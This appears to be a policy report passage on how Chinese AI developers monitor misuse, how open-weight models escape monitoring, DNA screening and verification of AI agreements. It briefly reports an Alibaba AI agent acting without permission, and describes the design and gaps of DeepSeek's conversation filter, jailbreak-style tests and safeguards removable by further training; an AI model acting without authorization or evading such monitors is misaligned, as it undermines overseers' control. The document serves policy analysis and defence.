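The grades for current harms depend heavily on how models behave in public safety tests, which outsiders can run without the developer's help. Zhipu and Alibaba do better there than Meta and xAI. The grades for risk assessment depend on tests for dangerous abilities that a company has run and described, and all three Chinese companies get an F. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute could list several sets of biology questions and compare some results with those of PhD scientists. It found no mention of biological or chemical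 tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Zhipu had tested the safety of GLM-5 but published no details.

So the Chinese companies get their worst grades in the area where not disclosing information lowers a grade most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, news reports and what the companies disclose. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which Zhipu answered but Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered, and another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Neither indicator is much evidence of a company's ability to catch an attacker.

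None of the indicators directly measures that ability. The institute tracks test results, written frameworks and whistleblower protections, among other things, but it has no figures for how many dangerous requests a company flags or how many of those a person reads. Its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's score does not reflect the Hugging Face breach.

The institute's reviewers criticized all three Chinese companies for leaving safety entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". The institute partly defends the companies on the grounds that laws and even draft standards influence companies in China more than voluntary promises do, so a company has less reason to write its own framework. That is a fair excuse where the law is detailed, but a poor one for biological misuse. The national standard for testing chatbots has no category for it, so a company that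 waits for instructions may never test for it.

### DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek has given the most detailed public account of how a Chinese service screens conversations. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on the model that made the company famous, its researchers describe the "risk control system" on their hosted chatbot:

1. After each exchange, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If nothing matches, the check ends there.
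2. If a word matches, the system sends the question and the answer to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, along with written instructions.
3. V3 checks the answer against 11 standards and names any that the answer violates.
4. The system uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

One of the 11 standards forbids help with hacking, terrorism, and making weapons or controlled biochemicals. DeepSeek was therefore looking for dangers that the national standard doesn't list, although its own staff helped write that standard. The other 10 standards cover topics such as insults, compliance with local policies, lottery predictions, and promises that the chatbot can't keep.

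The large model reads only the conversations that contain a keyword, so the design uses little compute, which suits a company short of chips. But the keyword list also limits what the system can catch. For example, if the list picked up 60% of dangerous questions and V3 correctly judged 95% of those, the system would catch 57%. A perfect V3 would raise the total only to 60%, whereas a list that picked up 90% would raise it to about 86%. Anthropic's newer classifiers also start with a check that uses little compute, but that check is a trained classifier rather than a list of words.

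Of the six steps a provider might take after a suspicious request, DeepSeek's paper covers only the automatic ones. The researchers don't mention human review of flagged conversations, account suspensions or reports to the police. The company may well do all three, since Chinese law requires it to act against users it finds breaking the law and to report them. But outsiders can't tell from the paper whether a user who asks about pathogens every day for a month gets more attention than one who asks once.

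DeepSeek tested the filter with 1,120 questions it wrote in Chinese and English on 28 sensitive subjects, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the questions. With the filter, the share fell to 8.5%, a little below OpenAI's o1 (9%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.7%) and far below GPT-4o (22%). The filter made a far greater difference when the testers tried to trick the models. R1 usually gave unsafe answers without it but rarely did with it.

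The filter that made the service safer also made it refuse more than a quarter of the test questions, compared with about one in 18 without it. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, because Anthropic counted refusals among ordinary requests and DeepSeek tested only sensitive ones. The average may also hide weak spots, since most of the 28 subjects have nothing to do with weapons or hacking (one covers relations between siblings and the care of elderly parents).

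The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, was less impressed with DeepSeek. It concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in security, performance, cost and adoption, and warned that their security shortcomings and censorship could pose risks to users and to national security. By comparing cost and adoption, CAISI was partly judging a commercial rival, so its conclusions call for some caution. They also don't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's own results, because R1 behaves so differently with and without the filter that the results depend on which version the testers used.

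CAISI has since put much of its effort into measuring how capable Chinese models are. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It also tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November 2025 and called it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. These results help estimate how much capability an attacker would lose by switching to a Chinese model, but they don't measure whether the provider would notice the attacker.

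### Alibaba and Zhipu

Alibaba has two groups working on safety, one in the team that builds its Qwen models and one in the company's general security department. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found it more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also said it had "properly addressed" a reported incident in which one of its AI agents acted without permission.

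The incident resembles, on a smaller scale, what has happened at American laboratories. Chinese developers evidently face the same problem of controlling agents, and at least one has dealt with it publicly. But Alibaba has not published a safety framework, which would commit it in advance to specific tests and specific steps if a model failed them.

Zhipu has no published framework either. The reviewers called it the most transparent of the three Chinese companies in the index and praised its incident response system and its precautions for internal use of new models. It has also begun to release some models more cautiously. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, reported in September 2026 that Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release gives a developer time to see how the first users behave before everyone gets access, so it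 is most useful to a company that monitors those users.

Zhipu reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find flaws in real software. Zhipu presented the score as a sign of the model's quality, while Anthropic uses the same test to judge whether a model has become dangerous. Zhipu therefore already has staff who can run such a test, but it has no public rule about which score would be too high.

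### Moonshot and the test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Chatham House judged in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) that the model could compete with the latest models from leading American laboratories. A week after the release, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) published a joint test of the model's hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

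The testers first asked Kimi K3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, while Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program they choose. The best models managed that for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

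The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

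Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from trying in either exercise. This is the clearest evidence about any of the seven Chinese developers, because technical staff from two governments watched what the model did. But the testers called their work preliminary and used only a few tests. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full abilities, so the results don't compare American safeguards with Chinese ones.

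The assessment also does not show whether Moonshot noticed what the testers were doing. The testers could check this by running a few of the same attacks from an ordinary account, without telling the company, and recording how long it took to suspend the account. Doing the same with an American provider would give a direct comparison of monitoring, which nobody seems to have published.

Moonshot may have tightened its safeguards since then. Concordia AI reported at the end of October that Moonshot's model, Kimi, was curbing cyber offense. If a new test confirms this, Moonshot will have corrected a serious weakness within about three months of two foreign governments pointing it out, though their report may not have been the reason.

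### ByteDance, MiniMax and Xiaomi

Outsiders know much less about the other three companies. Concordia AI reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had set up a new safety department by mid-October 2026. A company like ByteDance could fill such a department with staff who work on fraud, child safety and forbidden content, so the move is a good sign only if the department also employs people who can recognize dangerous science.

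The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade ByteDance, MiniMax or Xiaomi. It chose companies mainly by their position in an April 2026 ranking of models, so leaving these three out isn't a judgment on their safety. All three have to follow China's rules on accounts, logs and reporting when they offer chatbots to the public there. MiniMax also makes companion chatbots, so it probably has to detect users who are thinking of suicide, though that takes different skills from detecting attackers.

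### Promises by Chinese companies

The Chinese company Zhipu was among those that signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to write a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises, and that companies elsewhere had a mixed record. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Zhipu or from the French company Mistral, another signatory.

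In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance introduced its own commitments, with help from the state-linked research institute CAICT. DeepSeek joined the first round. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the new China AI Safety and Development Association presented a slightly longer version, with a little more about preventing the most serious risks, and DeepSeek was not listed. The company did not make clear publicly whether it objected to the additions or simply didn't take part. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

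The most substantial Chinese framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the nonprofit Concordia AI rather than a big company. They published it in 2025, and the laboratory released the results of its own tests for severe risks at the same time. According to AI Frontiers, this work builds on the best practice in other countries. A Chinese developer that wanted a framework could adapt this one, which is already written in Chinese by people who know the country's laws. Few have done so, which suggests that the obstacle is a lack of pressure rather than knowledge.

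### What Chinese evaluators have found

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major Chinese think tank with links to the state tested AI models that write software and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. This agrees with what the British and American testers later saw in Kimi K3. A state-linked institute has no obvious reason to exaggerate the failings of Chinese models, so the agreement makes both findings more credible.

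Concordia AI also runs a platform that regularly tests frontier models for severe risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. Both findings can be true, because a model may refuse a larger share of dangerous requests and still be riskier overall if the few answers it gives are much more useful to an attacker. Part of the rise could come from changes to the platform, which makes it hard to compare scores from before and after July.

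Concordia AI has some ties to the companies and laboratories it writes about. It helped write the Shanghai framework and organizes a safety forum at the government-backed conference where Chinese developers present their models. Its unflattering results suggest that it has kept a fair amount of independence, but neither it nor the think tank has reported seeing a company's logs.

### What would move the companies

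Law is the strongest influence on Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute lists penalties under various Chinese laws, including fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores and loss of a license. It also describes a draft standard from Shanghai that lists help with biological and chemical weapons, malicious software, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, but the evaluations it sets out for companies cover only the cyber risks. If the final version or a national standard included evaluations of biological risks, companies would probably begin testing for them within months, because regulators use such standards to judge whether a service is legal.

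The Chinese government may be moving toward requiring safety tests. The standards committee behind the 2025 safety framework produced a third edition in September 2026. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the most capable models to face a security review before release. Such a review would force companies to test for dangerous abilities, but the results might go only to the regulator. Foreigners would then see no more than they do now, even if the models had become much safer.

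Customers abroad, perhaps including WAICO's members, could press for logs and reviews when they buy hosted services. Their influence may be growing, since CAISI has found that DeepSeek's products are contributing to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models. But Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that free releases bring Chinese start-ups attention, investors and talent, and that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many users on their own computers. The start-ups' reputations therefore depend more on how good their models are than on how well they run a service.

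American pressure has so far focused on copying rather than safeguards. After the launch of Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale. Bessent said that sanctions and export blacklisting "will be on the table", Lawfare reports. A company can't escape a penalty for copying by improving its safeguards, so the threat gives Moonshot no reason to monitor its users. Washington could change this by telling Chinese companies which safeguards would count in their favor, for instance when it decides whether American firms may buy their services.

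Stock exchanges could require some disclosure. Alibaba, Xiaomi, Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where companies must promptly tell investors about events likely to affect the share price. A breach as large as the one at Hugging Face might have to be disclosed, but a suspended account wouldn't. The exchange could also require AI companies to describe each year how they test and monitor their models. That would be an inexpensive way to get the information the Future of Life Institute requests through questionnaires, and it would cover listed companies that don't answer them. The requirement wouldn't apply to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are private.

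A serious incident might have the quickest effect. An article in Lawfare predicts that people will use very capable Chinese models for hacking that embarrasses the Communist Party, and that regulation will follow because the Party dislikes political risk. American experience somewhat supports this. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face breach, and the White House accord came about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed it. But a hacking scandal would probably lead to rules about hacking, which would do little to help detect biological misuse, where waiting for the first incident could be disastrous.

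### The public record, company by company

In the table, "does not" appears only where a source reports that something is missing or that a safeguard failed in a test. "No public evidence" means that the company may follow the practice, but none of the documents and assessments described above shows that it does. "No public evidence" is least informative for ByteDance, MiniMax and Xiaomi, which outsiders have examined least.

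| Developer | Published safety framework | Own tests for dangerous abilities | Detection of misuse on its hosted service | Public reports on misuse | Public record of incidents with its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes | Yes, regularly | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Does not publish one | No public evidence for V4 | Yes, by keywords and a second model (2025) | No public evidence | No public evidence |
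| Alibaba | Does not publish one | No public evidence for Qwen 3.5 Max | It has a security team, but no public evidence of what the team looks for | No public evidence | Yes, one case involving an agent |
| Zhipu | Does not publish one | Safety tests of GLM-5, without details | No public evidence | No public evidence | It has a response system, but no public evidence of reports |
| Moonshot | No public evidence | No public evidence | Kimi K3 did not block attempted cyberattacks in July 2026; Concordia AI later reported new curbs | No public evidence | No public evidence |
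| ByteDance | No public evidence | No public evidence | It has a new safety department, but no public evidence of what the department looks for | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| MiniMax | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Xiaomi | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |

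## Whether openly released models can be monitored

Moonshot can tighten the filters on its chatbot, as it seems to have done since July, but this makes no difference to someone who runs Kimi K3 on their own computer. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what such a person asks, doesn't know how many copies exist, and has no account to suspend. Thirty-two technology companies and industry groups that campaign for open models conceded in a joint letter in July 2026 that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

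Governments can still try to make a model less dangerous before its release, impose duties on firms that host copies for others, or stop an attacker at a later step that requires more than a model.

### Why Gates's condition is so hard to meet

In August, Gates proposed a law that would bar companies from copying a model elsewhere and removing its monitoring. Most of his plan puts duties on companies, which regulators can locate and fine. But when a model is openly released, this condition depends on what unknown people do with the copies they download.

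A developer's license could forbid users to remove monitoring, but that would stop only people who obey licenses. Some developers impose no such ban. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets anyone alter the model and pass it on. A developer could also build monitoring into the software that runs the model, but users control their own machines, so that software can't be relied on to report them.

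Taking down a model's weights after release doesn't help much. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that copies would remain online. A law restricting open models in 2027 would therefore leave those from 2026 in circulation, and would reduce the danger only to the extent that later models are more useful to an attacker.

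### How much of the world's AI use is at stake

Kimi K3, Zhipu's GLM models, Xiaomi's MiMo and DeepSeek's V4 are open-weight. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, but in spring 2026 it kept its best one closed for the first time. ByteDance's leading products are also closed. American companies have released open models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss, as has the French company Mistral. But the strongest American models are available only as hosted services, and Webster wrote in July that Chinese laboratories supply nearly all up-to-date open language models.

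Chinese models handle about 61% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models, according to National Law Review. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so this figure probably overstates the Chinese share of overall AI use. About 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen models.

The altered models can be hard to recognize. In March, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a government-supported model, and people who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes this case and that of Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, which uses Qwen. If someone misused the Rakuten model, DeepSeek would have no record of it, and a Chinese monitoring law wouldn't apply to Rakuten's servers in Japan.

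The table shows who could monitor a copy of Kimi K3, depending on where it runs.

| Where the copy runs | Who can read the requests | Which government could require monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service in China | Moonshot | China |
| A ready-made service from an American company | That company | The United States |
| Machines that a customer rents in Ohio and sets up himself | Normally only the customer | The United States could make the cloud company identify him |
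| The user's own computer in Ohio | Only the user | None in practice, unless the police already suspect him |

Chinese monitoring rules would reach only the first row. American rules would be just as powerless over someone in Chengdu who had downloaded Llama.

### Testing a model and withholding the weights

The surest way to keep a dangerous model away from unsupervised users is to test it before release and withhold the weights if it fails. The test has to be stricter than for a hosted model, which may be acceptable even if it can answer detailed questions about viruses, as long as classifiers and reviewers screen its use. Testers have to find out what an open model can do without safeguards, because some people will run it that way.

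Kimi K3 shows how such a test could have worked. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American testers reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. The gap gave Moonshot a good opportunity to reconsider, but the testers had no power to delay publication, and Moonshot seems to have had no public rule about what result would make it wait.

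In his reply to the July letter, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open weights and proposed making such safety tests mandatory for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. AI Central's *Cui Bono* correctly notes that his proposals fit Anthropic's commercial position. But a test that applies equally to Claude and Kimi is easier to defend than one aimed only at open models.

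Testers can overlook an ability, and users can improve a model after its release by training it further or connecting it to other programs. The capability limit for publication should therefore be below the level at which the model itself becomes dangerous. Other developers also have to cooperate. If DeepSeek holds a model back and a competitor publishes an equally capable one two months later, the release has been delayed by two months. That delay is quite useful against hacking, because software companies can fix many flaws in that time, but it is less useful against a new disease.

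### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Chinese regulators' 2025 safety framework suggests removing weapons-related science from training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment published a month earlier, gives some reason to think this works. It compares language models of 6.9 billion parameters that researchers trained from scratch. For some of the models, the researchers first removed texts on "dual-use" biology, meaning biology that could help with either medicine or weapons, from the training data.

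The filtered models performed as well as the others on general tests but did badly on questions chosen to indicate knowledge of biological threats. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the text of 2,000 books. Most safeguards can be undone with much less training, because developers usually add them near the end of training, when they teach a model to refuse certain questions, and the knowledge stays in the model.

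The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal processing to break down when the model approaches a dangerous subject. They found that circuit breaking and filtering complement each other.

There are several reasons not to rely on filtering alone:

- Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), about 400 times as many as the models in the experiment. A model that large might work out from ordinary biology what a small one can't.
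- The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them in a document or they found it through a search tool. Filtering would therefore hinder a beginner more than a trained biologist who knows which papers to look for.
- A well-funded group could use far more than 300 million tokens.
- Filtering is much less suited to hacking. A model learns to find flaws in software from the same code and manuals that teach it to repair them.

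Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a safeguard on a model as large as Kimi K3 can survive a determined effort to remove it. Still, filtering has a practical advantage over the other options because only the developer has to cooperate. Vaccine researchers who need the missing knowledge could use a hosted model that has it, where the provider can check their identity and keep records.

### Duties on companies that run models for others

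Few people can run the largest open models at home. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory requires about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Most users will therefore rent computing power or pay for access to a hosted copy, which gives governments a company to regulate.

A company that hosts an open model and sells access to it can log and screen requests just as the developer could. Zhipu's models, for instance, are available on Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A law that covered only developers would leave out such services, so the duty to monitor should apply to whoever runs the model for the public.

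Companies that rent out bare machines are a harder case. They know who each customer is and how much computing power it uses, but they normally don't look at what the customer does with it, and a hospital or bank may have chosen them for that reason. A government could still require them to verify their customers. The American chip rule of 16 November similarly requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

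But the chip rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from training models. Its licensing limit, the computing power of about 750 H100s, is about forty times what one copy of Kimi K3 needs. A limit low enough to catch a single attacker would also cover many ordinary businesses. It would still miss anyone who owned the hardware, used a smaller model that fits on a desktop computer, or used data centers in countries without the rule.

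The US government has considered imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host AI models, though only for Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* relayed an Axios report in July that the options included an executive order to do this. Officials also discussed sanctions and security warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models at all.

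Such pressure could make monitoring worse. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and former White House adviser, favored creating enough legal uncertainty to keep regulated businesses away from Chinese models. But he warned against scaring off the big cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". Amazon is much more likely than those providers to keep logs and respond to police requests. If the purpose is safety, the US would do better to let American companies host Chinese models on the condition that they monitor how the models are used, and to set the same condition for American open models.

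### Screening orders for DNA

DNA suppliers have a chance to stop an attacker even if he used an open model on a private computer. They compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a plausible reason to want it.

American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have worked mainly through research funding. A 2024 framework required federally funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, and Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. Rules attached to grants don't cover people who spend their own money, who are a greater concern than university departments.

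China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and "special biological agents", and it forbids individuals to buy or own them. In that respect it is stricter than the American framework, but it doesn't explicitly require DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences. GenScript, which has large operations in China, belongs to an international group of suppliers that have promised to do so. ITHome reports that China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of certain technology for working with pathogens. The proposal shows some concern about the danger but doesn't regulate DNA orders.

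The US could follow China by extending its rule to private buyers, and China could follow the US by adding an explicit duty to screen sequences.

DNA screening also has gaps, because some suppliers don't do it and laboratories can buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past some screening software. The software's makers improved it, but it still missed a few percent of the most worrying sequences. This matters for Gates's proposal because he is especially concerned about models that design new molecules.

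DNA screening can still add a lot to weaker protections. Suppose that filtering training data stops half of all attackers and screening stops 80% of the rest. Of 100 attackers, 10 would get past both. The real number might be higher, because someone who knows enough biology to manage without a model's help is probably better at deceiving a supplier. Screening doesn't prevent cyberattacks, which don't require a physical purchase.

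### The case for publishing weights

The July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had more than 270 signatories within two weeks. Google and OpenAI signed after its launch, and Anthropic was the only large American developer of language models that didn't sign, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026).

The signatories, whose text appears in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. This matters even more in poorer countries. A clinic in Senegal could adapt a free model to a local language and run it without sending patients' records abroad. Xiao Qian makes the Chinese version of the argument in China Daily, contrasting the view of AI as a strategic asset with the view of it as a global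 public good.

Open weights also protect users from losing access to a model because of a foreign government. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, most of the world lost access to it until 1 July, according to National Law Review. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A company with its own copy of GLM-5.2 did not face that risk. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* accepts that nobody can recall released weights but argues they are worth having because they end this dependence on a single supplier.

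The letter adds that outsiders can examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards for it. *Deep Ignorance* is an example, since its experiments required full access to a model's weights. The letter also argues that people who defend computer networks need models as capable as the attackers'. A hosted model that refuses to discuss an attack is of little use to someone trying to stop one.

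Some of the signatories have a financial interest. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run models, and Meta's free models undercut competitors that charge for theirs. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the arguments support having good open models, not publishing every model regardless of its test results. The clinic in Senegal, for example, doesn't need a model that can design a pathogen. Although outsiders can find a dangerous fault in an open model, they can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

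The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, says some people want a law that deals with catastrophic risks but never stops anyone from publishing an open model, and that no law can do both. He was discussing the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from one Democrat and one Republican that would require safety frameworks and incident reports. His point is strongest for biology. In cybersecurity, open models also help people defend against attacks, so it isn't obvious that withholding one would prevent more harm than it caused.

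### Whether Beijing will hold models back

At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi urged people to "encourage open source". Webster notes in Tech Policy Press that the next of his four points was to make AI secure and controllable, so the speech didn't rule out restrictions. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu had already taken part in official talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

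On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. Companies would need a license to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and the largest used about a fifth as many.
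- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

None of these conditions measures whether a model can help an attacker. The rule might not cover a small model that is excellent at virology, but it could cover another model because it is one of the ten safest in the world.

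The draft would also give open releases automatic licenses and exempt technology that is already public. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and went ahead with open releases, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which cites a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. In mid-November, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list itself as a draft.

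For now, China can track open releases and hasn't chosen to stop them. But if officials later stopped granting licenses for open releases automatically, they could hold back a particular model without a new law. In ChinaTalk's view, the draft gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final version appears, which would be bad for safety.

Under the draft, whether a Chinese company needs an export license also depends on how it sells its AI abroad. It would need no license to let foreigners use a model over the internet, but it would need one to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines. If it used its own cloud servers abroad, which the ministry calls relatively controllable, it could get an automatic license. The cloud arrangement is a little like Gates's idea of keeping open models on supervised platforms, except that the draft doesn't require the company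 to monitor anyone.

### What an agreement on open models could contain

Neither government can promise the other that it will monitor private copies of open models, and neither is likely to give up such models. But they have a common purpose to start from, which is keeping dangerous AI hacking technology from non-state actors. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that China's commerce ministry, explaining the October draft, said some of this technology could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if such actors acquired it.

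An agreement on biology seems the most realistic. Each government would require its developers to filter dangerous biological information out of the training data for open models, and to test the finished model without its safeguards before publishing the weights. Each would also require DNA suppliers to screen every order. The agreement would be a fairly small burden on open developers, because most of their users never need the filtered information.

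The governments could add a waiting period, during which a new frontier model would be available only as a hosted service. Thirty days would match the period already requested under the American testing program, and would be almost three times as long as Moonshot planned to wait with Kimi K3. Chinese companies might object that they don't have enough chips to serve everyone who wants to try a new model, but they could limit the number of users for a month. The provider would see what people tried to do with the model, and software companies would have time to fix the flaws the model found. For hacking, I doubt the two governments would agree to much more, since both want capable models for defense and spying.

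They would also have to decide which models the rules cover. One possible compromise is 10²⁶ operations, a figure that appears in both the Chinese draft and California's SB 53. Results on an agreed set of biology and hacking tests would be a fairer measure, because if no released Chinese model has reached 10²⁶ operations, an agreement based on that figure would at first bind only Americans, which the Senate would surely notice.

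The two governments could give companies that sell access to open models in either country the same duties as the original developers to keep logs and review suspicious requests. That would cover Amazon when it runs GLM and Alibaba's cloud service if it runs Llama. It wouldn't cover a data center in a third country, or a developer such as Mistral if it published a model that had failed the tests. The two governments would therefore eventually need to bring other countries into the agreement.

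## Whether each country could check the other's monitoring

If the two governments signed an agreement on AI, each would want to know whether the other was keeping it. Specialists call the methods for finding out verification. For hosted models, an inspector would have to establish three things about the other country:

- Companies really do monitor the services they have declared.
- Nobody runs a large service that the country has not declared.
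- Someone acts on the alerts.

The governments would first have to agree on what counts as monitoring. Gates made a similar point in August, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a testing body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. According to the Indian Express, Gates called this "a silly conversation" because nobody had settled the criteria, and compared it to debating which restaurant to meet in to discuss taxation. A promise to monitor "responsibly" is too vague for an inspector to check, but an inspector could check whether a developer logs every request, runs it through a classifier of an agreed accuracy, and has a person look at flagged exchanges within a day.

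### Why missiles were easier to count

Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show whether a company reads its flagged conversations. Unlike a silo, which stays in place, a company's classifier can be switched off in seconds and back on before an inspector arrives. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that satellites and spies are of limited use here because no state can reliably learn in detail what another state's computers are doing.

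They also find it generally harder to verify how people use AI than how companies develop it. People use models in many places and ways, and checking that use exposes more private information. A small amount of use might be enough to make a weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of all use.

Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They reached the second rating despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will soon get much more out of each chip. But neither government appears to have begun such an effort.

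*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six fairly independent ways to check a country's large-scale use of AI. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The technical methods need years of research before they could withstand a country determined to cheat. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

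### Finding the data centers

The simplest first step is for each government to give the other a list of its large data centers and the chips in them. The list would show where the computers are but very little about what they do, so sharing it is less sensitive than it may sound. The US and the Soviet Union likewise told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The other side then has to look for anything missing from the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how large a data center must be before outsiders can find it. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last column below gives a rough upper limit on how many copies of Kimi K3 a data center of that size could run, using the earlier figure of 18 H100s per copy.

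| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What shows from outside | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size | About 550 |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 55 |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-meter container | 5 |

One program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. These results apply only if nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried could perhaps conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult.

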